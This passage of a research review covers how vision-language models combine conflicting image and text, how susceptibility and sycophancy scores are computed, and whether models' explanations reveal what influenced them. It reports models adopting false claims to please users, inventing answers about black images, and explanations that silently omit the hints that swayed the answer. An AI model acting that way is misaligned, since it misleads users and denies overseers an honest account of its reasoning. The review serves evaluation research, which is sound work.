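The rule could reconcile the earlier results, although Barua and colleagues didn't rerun those experiments. Hua and colleagues used bare labels as captions, which probably supply less evidence than a detailed description. A long polynomial supplies little evidence to a model that can't solve it, so the model relies on the plot. The chest X-ray models recognised few findings from the image, so there was little visual evidence to outweigh a note that named a disease. Measuring the single-source scores could test each of these explanations. If the preference had changed while the evidence stayed the same, the weights would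 have to be different.

### Combining odds without combining answers

A model can combine evidence and still give an answer that comes entirely from one source. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six open VLMs to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line, a task that allows compromise answers. The image showed the marker as a blob that varied in fuzziness, and a sentence gave its position as a range that varied in width. On conflict trials the two positions differed slightly.

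The researchers used each model's errors when given one source to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the image. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted less than the ideal observer would. A model that matched the ideal would have a slope of 1, and the models' slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Between 39% and 78% of the answers were the exact midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore mean that the model copies the text on most trials and reads the image on the others. The additive rule is compatible with this because it predicts how likely a model is to follow each source, not that a single answer will lie between them.

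Some models do not simply take a weighted average of text and image. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models the same length, position or distance as both text and image, with no conflict between the two. On a line-length task, many of the models relied less on the image when it was blurred. GPT-5 Mini could work out distances in a maze almost perfectly from the text, but it still gave too much weight to its less accurate reading of the image. Llama-4 Maverick's errors were smaller than those of the best weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers, and a random forest fitted its behaviour better than any weighted average did. Two weights may therefore be too few to predict how some of the stronger models combine text and image.

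### Failing to see and failing to use what is seen

Whereas Barua and colleagues damaged both sources and left the prior unchanged, Xie and Alanwar changed the prior by rewording the question. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object" in a marked box. Naming the banana made the six models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. As the researchers faded the colour in the photographs, naming the object had a larger relative effect in five of the six models. The additive rule predicts this, since a fixed contribution from the prior matters more when there is less evidence against it. However, a numerical prediction from each model's own prior failed a calibration check, so the agreement is only qualitative.

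A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to encode the blue, or it may have encoded it but answered from prior knowledge. A better vision encoder would help only in the first case. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour to test whether ten VLMs internally encode the colour they are shown.

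Researchers showed each model a blue banana and an ordinary yellow one and measured the distance between its internal vectors for the two. If models failed because they did not see the colour, this distance should be smaller when they answered wrongly. The ratio of the average distance for successes to the average for failures ranged from 0.81 to 1.20, with no consistent direction. Linear probes could also identify the colour from early layers, and they were about equally confident whether the model went on to favour blue or yellow. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, the distance predicted the outcome barely better than chance.

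The paper's other main result is that, across seven models, the gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at the last layer had a correlation of 0.847 with success. This is weaker than it sounds, because success means that "blue" has the higher score at that layer, which makes the correlation close to true by definition.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also copied vectors from a run with the yellow banana into a run with the blue one, at a layer where the two answers compete. This switched between 60% and 84% of the outputs from the picture's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the vectors at the image's positions had most or all of the same effect, while replacing only those at the text's positions had almost none. The answer therefore depends on the contents of the image vectors at that layer. But the copied vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana, so the test can't show why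 a model would disregard a blue one.

Shifting the vectors of three models in the direction that separates odd-coloured pictures from ordinary ones raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The shift worked better in an early layer than where the answers compete. The models were already right on at least 83.6% of the test pictures before the shift, but most of their errors remained after it.

These findings are good evidence that models can register a colour and fail to report it. They may not extend to details that are harder to see, such as the exact number of objects in a crowded picture.

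The additive rule can't distinguish the two failures because it estimates image evidence from the model's answer when given only the image. If the model answers yellow, the rule assigns weak image evidence whether or not the model encoded the blue. Distinguishing the failures requires access to the model's internal vectors.

### Where the weights might come from

Barua and colleagues fit the weights separately for each model and set of questions, so a new task needs a new fit, and they don't explain the weights. In two of the three model families with a larger version, the larger model gave text relatively less weight. Gemma3's ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 0.96–1.27 at 4 billion parameters to 0.80–0.90 at 12 billion.

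Part of the text's influence could come from its position. The image always came before the text in these prompts, and several models in the test by Lee, Yoon and Kim favoured whichever passage they received last. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed would show how much of the influence is due to position.

Training may also help predict which source a model will follow. Xie and Alanwar studied this in robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They replaced the instruction with one that named a different task in the same scene. In a scene that allowed ten tasks, where only the instruction had identified the task during training, the policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes whose layout had always revealed the task, it did so at most 1% of the time. This suggests that a model learns to ignore a source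 that added no information in training. But in the scenes whose layout revealed the task, a second policy, π₀.₅, still carried out 28% of the new instructions and completed neither the original nor the new task in 42% of the trials, so policies can rely on the instruction to different degrees even in the same kind of scene.

A direct test did not support the idea that a source's weight depends only on how well it predicts the right action. The researchers trained a policy on images with a coloured square in the corner that always identified the task, so under this idea the square should have competed with the instruction. When the two conflicted, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The instruction already identified the task, and the base model had learned to use instructions before this training began, so the policy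 had little to gain from learning to use the square. Something similar could favour text in VLMs built from an already trained language model, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Setting the choice from outside

A user who knows which source to trust may not need to know where the weights come from. Pan and colleagues developed a way to set a model's preference without training it:

1. Run the model on an image with a conflicting text, on the image alone, and on the text alone.
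2. Copy one attention head's output from the image-only run into the conflict run and measure how far the answer moves towards the image. Do the same with the text-only run and the text's answer.
3. Score the head by the smaller of the two effects, so that it ranks high only if it can move the answer both ways.
4. Take the 30 highest-scoring heads out of more than 1,000. In these heads, raise the attention scores of the trusted source's tokens and lower those of the other source's tokens.

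Ten examples were enough to find the heads, and the same heads worked on three other tests. The shift in step 4 is so large that it almost completely hides the distrusted source from the top head, while the rest of the network still receives both sources.

The table gives results on MC², a set of 2,000 conflicts between photographs and text. "Instruction" means the prompt told the model to answer from the trusted source.

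| Model | Image trusted: no change | Image trusted: instruction | Image trusted: heads | Image alone, no text | Text trusted: no change | Text trusted: instruction | Text trusted: heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 61.1% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 42.2% | 64.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 48.8% | 59.8% | 84.4% | 55.3% | 68.7% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% | 38.8% | 61.0% | 86.8% | 54.6% | 57.8% | 84.5% |
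| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 82.5% | 56.8% | 68.4% | 86.0% |

Changing the heads worked better than an instruction in both directions. Changing 30 random heads had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the choice of heads matters. However, changing all the heads worked nearly as well as changing the best 30, so limiting the change to the best heads adds little to its effect.

If the image is the trusted source, removing the text works better than changing the heads. InternVL3-8B answered 82.5% of the questions correctly from the image alone, but 51.7% with the text present and the heads changed. Keeping both sources can still be useful because they usually agree. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.5% when the text matched the image, nine points more than with the image alone.

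Pan and colleagues therefore added a version that intervenes strongly only when the sources seem to conflict. It compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and treats a large difference as a sign of conflict. On the sample used to set the threshold, it recognised 83% of the conflicts and 74% of the matching pairs. It needs two extra runs for every question.

Either version requires someone to name the trusted source in advance. That could suit a warehouse that always trusts today's photograph over last month's inventory. It is less useful to someone who has a photograph and a caption and doesn't know which is wrong. The additive rule can't help in that case, because a confident misreading of the picture produces as much evidence as a correct reading.

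## What the susceptibility scores measure

Deng and colleagues counted how often a model chose the text's answer over the image's, while Lee and colleagues counted how many of a model's X-ray readings changed from correct to incorrect. These two scores cannot be converted into each other, and other experiments use different ones. Calculating every score from the same 100 invented answers makes the differences easier to see.

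### One set of answers, six scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from images alone and gets 80 right. It then answers them again with a false claim added to each. The rows show its original answers, and the columns show its answers with the claim.

| Answer from the image alone | Right with claim | Claimed answer with claim | Other wrong answer with claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 27 | 9 | 80 |
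| Claimed answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other wrong answer | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 41 | 9 | 100 |

Assume also that the model always gives the claimed answer when it has only the text.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 80 − (44 + 6) | 30 points | How much worse are the answers overall? |
| Normalised accuracy | 50 / 80 | 62.5% | How much of the original accuracy is left? |
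| Switch-to-wrong rate | (27 + 9) / 80 | 45% | How often does the model lose a right answer? |
| Context-aligned error rate | 27 / (27 + 9) | 75% | When it loses one, how often does it give the claimed answer? |
| Text preference ratio | (27 + 4) / (27 + 4 + 44) | 41.3% | When the sources differ and the model follows one, how often is it the text? |
| Text-following rate | (27 + 10 + 4) / 100 | 41% | How many answers match the claim? |

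The model lost 36 right answers, but its accuracy fell by only 30 points because six wrong answers became right. The text-following rate and the text preference ratio are close by coincidence. The text-following rate includes ten answers that the model had already given without the claim. The text preference ratio leaves out those ten questions because both sources support the same answer, and it leaves out the 15 answers that match neither source.

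If the 27 right answers that changed to the claimed answer had instead changed to unrelated wrong answers, the first three scores would be the same. The context-aligned error rate would fall to 0%, the text preference ratio to 4/48, or 8.3%, and the text-following rate to 14%. The claim would cause just as many errors, but by confusing the model rather than by leading it to adopt the claimed answer.

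### Answers that would have changed anyway

A false claim has no obvious way of helping a model, so the six answers that changed from wrong to right suggest that the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If so, some of the 36 answers that changed from right to wrong may have changed for the same reason.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two causes in 11 commercial models, using text-only questions. They replayed a conversation in which the model had answered a question and the user had objected. Then they replayed it with the objection deleted and everything else the same. The effect of an objection is

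(share of answers that change with the objection) − (share that change without it)

The second share can be large. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers even though no one had objected to them. If the invented model lost eight of its 80 right answers when asked again without the claim, the claim would account for 35 percentage points of its 45% switch-to-wrong rate.

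Always taking the model's most likely answer makes the result repeatable but hides how often the model gives in across random draws. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives in on 20% of draws would score 0% under this procedure. By the same logic, a model that gives in on 60% of draws would score 100%. Gupta and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 20 answers to each question. Lee and colleagues ran each model once on deterministic settings, so their chest X-ray results have no estimate of how much answers vary between draws. Their results do include a useful comparison with reliable context, which also changed an average of 28.8% of the correct answers.

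### Keeping only the questions that models answer correctly

Zhang and colleagues kept only the 920 questions that all 11 of their models had answered correctly, which removed many that a strong model can answer. GPT-4o got 86.4% of the original 2,000 right, or about 1,728, so its susceptibility score is based on the easier questions, which make up little more than half of those it could answer.

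Huang and Zhang asked each model 240 questions about everyday moral judgments, 21 times each, to see which answers were settled. The effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model's answers were divided than on questions it always answered the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points on average but 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers were most divided. These results suggest that the same model can look firm or gullible depending on whether the questions are easy or hard.

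Settled answers also changed, though less often. There were so many of them that they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions. Keeping only settled answers would lower those models' scores, but not to near zero.

The opposite error is to include answers that the model got right by chance. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which the model's recorded answer was one it rarely gave. The models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A score that counted these changes as yielding to the user would mostly measure which answers the models already favored.

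A second check can remove many lucky guesses. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of text-only models, keeps a question only if the model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are swapped. With four options and independent guesses, a model that guesses passes one check a quarter of the time and both one time in 16. The paper then counts a question as flipped if any one of several wrong opinions changes the answer, so its flip rate is higher than the rate for a typical single opinion.

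### The wording of the claim and the answers allowed

In ConText-VQA, every message named the wrong answer it argued for, whereas the denials that Zhu and colleagues used on reasoning models only said that the model's answer was incorrect. The two kinds of message may measure different weaknesses. When Huang and Zhang compared them, models' rankings under one were almost unrelated to their rankings under the other (an average correlation of −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its answers 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the dispute, which had an effect of 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opinion.

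A difference like this can also produce a false conclusion within one test. SycEval, a text-only test of sycophancy, reported that models give in more often to objections made before they answer than to objections made afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the early objection always named an answer for the model to adopt, while the two mildest late objections named none. They added a late objection that names an answer, and naming one raised the share of answers that matched the user's by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons.

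Even the instruction to reply in a fixed format can change the result. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction out of the user's objection and into the original question, and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, the rate of giving in to the objection rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

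Answer options give the model help that a user's question would not. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which replaces parts of an input with conflicting material, models scored 25 to 60 points higher with options than when they answered in their own words. With yes-or-no questions, pressure can make a model say "no" more often whatever the question. Huang and Zhang therefore asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A preference for "no" pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions and largely cancels out.

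Forced choice also prevents a model from saying that the sources disagree, which may be the best response to a conflict. In the chest X-ray test, Lee and colleagues accepted only a letter from A to L and counted anything else as wrong. If a model read the X-ray correctly but replied that the note contradicted it and declined to choose, it would be counted as having lost a correct answer.

Adding "None of the above" doesn't necessarily solve this. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) includes a test with pictures of birds and dogs in which "None of the above" was the only correct option. When the other options described the animals without naming them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" less than 4% of the time. InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 17.7% of the birds and 33.5% of the dogs. A model that rarely chooses this option when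 it is clearly correct can't be expected to choose it when a caption and a photograph disagree.

### Refusals counted as sycophancy

A scoring rule can also count a refusal as the failure it is meant to detect. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each and replaced the pictures with black images. They were looking for what they call visual sycophancy, in which a model registers that the picture is missing but invents an answer anyway. They injected no claim, so this use of "sycophancy" is broader than agreement with something a user has said.

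Their procedure had three steps:

1. Check whether the black image makes the model more likely to say that the picture is blank.
2. Check whether blanking the picture changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers.
3. Check whether the model commits to an answer instead of refusing.

The first two steps left 6,828 of the 9,000 cases. In the third, the researchers compared the likelihood the model assigned to its own response, averaged over the tokens, with the likelihood it assigned to the best of several prewritten refusals. If its own response was likelier, they labelled the case visual sycophancy, reasoning that any response about an empty picture had to be invented.

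But many of the responses were refusals in which the model said the image was completely black. A model also almost always assigns a higher probability to its own response than to a sentence someone else wrote in advance, regardless of their content. The third test therefore gave the same result in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases, including 4,299 in which the response was a refusal.

In the version of November 2026, Hong and Quan let a judge model read each response and decide whether it was a refusal. They didn't rerun the models. The correction changed the overall rate as follows:

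6,827 / 9,000 = 75.9%

(6,827 − 4,299) / 9,000 = 28.1%

The share of proper refusals rose from 0% to 47.8%. Hong and Quan withdrew their claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse. The table lists five of the nine models.

| Model | Visual sycophancy, original rule | Visual sycophancy, corrected | Invented an answer about a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
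| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.3% | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 79.9% | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 70.3% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 32.0% | 31.9% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, which had looked like the worst model, turned out to be the best, and the correlation between accuracy and visual sycophancy changed from +0.60 to −0.65. Hong and Quan had already reported that Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer only 1.1% of the time, so comparing the two columns for that model alone would have exposed the error.

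The corrected score still has to be read alongside the neighbouring columns. Molmo2-4B's rate of 31.9% is lower than Pixtral's, yet it answered almost every question about a black image. Most of those answers are counted under other labels because the model didn't pass the first two steps. The last column is a better guide to whether a model will invent an answer.

### How accurate a judge has to be

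Reading the responses fixed the error, but the result now depends on the judge. Hong and Quan checked 200 of its decisions by hand and found about 95% of them correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge makes mistakes on 5% of answers of either kind. If the true text-following rate is 41%, the measured rate will be

0.95 × 41% + 0.05 × 59% = 41.9%

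If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%

The first error barely changes the rate, while the second more than triples it. A judge needs to be far more accurate to compare two models that seldom follow misleading context than to show that one model often follows it.

People don't always agree on these decisions either. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.70 and agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.63, so the judge was about as reliable as a person.

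### Tests in which the text is always false

As with MAD-Bench, a model that rejected every claim would look perfect in a test with only false ones. To see what that would cost, suppose that the invented model gets 95 questions right when the added claims are true, which is 15 more than with the image alone. It loses 30 points when the claims are false. If a share f of the claims it meets are false, the text helps on balance as long as

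15 × (1 − f) > 30 × f

which holds when f is below one third. A warehouse with mostly accurate records should let this model read them, despite its switch-to-wrong rate of 45%.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures accuracy with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. It reports four kinds of change separately, according to whether the opinion was right and whether the answer got better or worse. Under this scheme, the six wrong answers that became right despite a false claim would count as self-corrections, a rate of 6/20, or 30%.

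True claims can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that copies whatever it reads will correct all its mistakes. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of sycophancy in medical VLMs, compares how often models correct their mistakes after hints with and without the right answer. A model that re-examines the image should improve after both kinds of hint, while one that only agrees with the hint should improve only when it contains the answer.

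Scores for true and false text can also cover different questions. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference ratio of 13% with true descriptions of everyday photographs and 29% with false ones, and concluded that the model was poor at telling true text from false. But when the description is true, the model's answer from the picture differs from the text mostly because the model misread the picture or worded its answer differently. True descriptions also raised the model's accuracy by about seven points. Accuracy is the safer measure here because it covers the same questions in both conditions.

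### Whether an explanation reveals the influence

If a model explained that it had followed a caption, a user could check the caption. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested how often explanations mention such influences. They gave four open models three sets of questions, one about coloured polygons, one about recoloured photographs, and one about art styles and visual similarity. They then endorsed a wrong option with marks on the image, a written hint, or both, leaving the evidence for the right answer intact.

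The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without an endorsement. They call an error silent if the model chose the endorsed option and its explanation mentioned no endorsement. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 polygon pictures, the results were:

| Outcome | Marks on the image | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong option | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) |
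| Chose it and mentioned an endorsement | 4 | 43 |
| Chose it silently | 40 (80%) | 6 (12%) |

The model became more open about the endorsements and slightly worse at resisting them. The silent error rate alone would suggest a huge improvement, because it can fall in two ways:

silent errors = errors × (1 − share of errors that mention an endorsement)

The first factor rose from 88% to 98%, and the second fell from 91% to 12%. Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data. The rise in errors is no longer clear once they allow for all their comparisons, but the fall in silent errors is much larger than chance would explain. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern on polygons. On recoloured photographs, all four models made more errors and more silent errors with the hint.

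The explanations also usually left out at least one of the influences. In the 49 errors the model made with both endorsements present, its explanation mentioned only the written hint 35 times, only the marks three times, both five times and neither six times. A user who read the explanations would usually learn about the hint but not the marks, though the marks alone had misled the model 44 times.

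A model can mention an endorsement without following it. Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned one in 40 of 49 answers about recoloured photographs but followed it in only two. GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed option in 19 of 22 answers about art style and visual similarity but never mentioned an endorsement.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the models to state the visual evidence and mention any endorsement, but this didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still chose the endorsed option 39 times. On 65 recoloured photographs, its error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

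A model's explanation may not cause the answer that follows it. On 50 photographs with misleading endorsements, the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanation with the one it had written without the endorsements. The model then chose the right option 30 times, up from three. It chose correctly 38 times when they replaced the explanation with only its earlier answer, and once when they kept the explanation but removed the parts that identified the answer.

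The same may be true of the math problems on which Islam and colleagues recovered most of the right answers by restoring a model's earlier reasoning. But the photographs are a different task and the edited explanations were often vague, so testing this would require restoring the answer without the reasoning on the math problems too.

### What a sound test reports

A reader can judge a susceptibility score if the researchers report:

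- the counts of every kind of answer before and after the claim, with refusals and reports of a conflict in columns of their own
- how often the answers change on a rerun without the claim, using several random samples per question
- results for true and irrelevant text alongside the results for false text
- how many questions they dropped, why, and how settled each model's answers were on the rest
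- results for more than one wording, answer format and writer of the false text
- how often the judge agrees with people on each kind of answer
- which sources each explanation mentions, matched with whether that answer followed them
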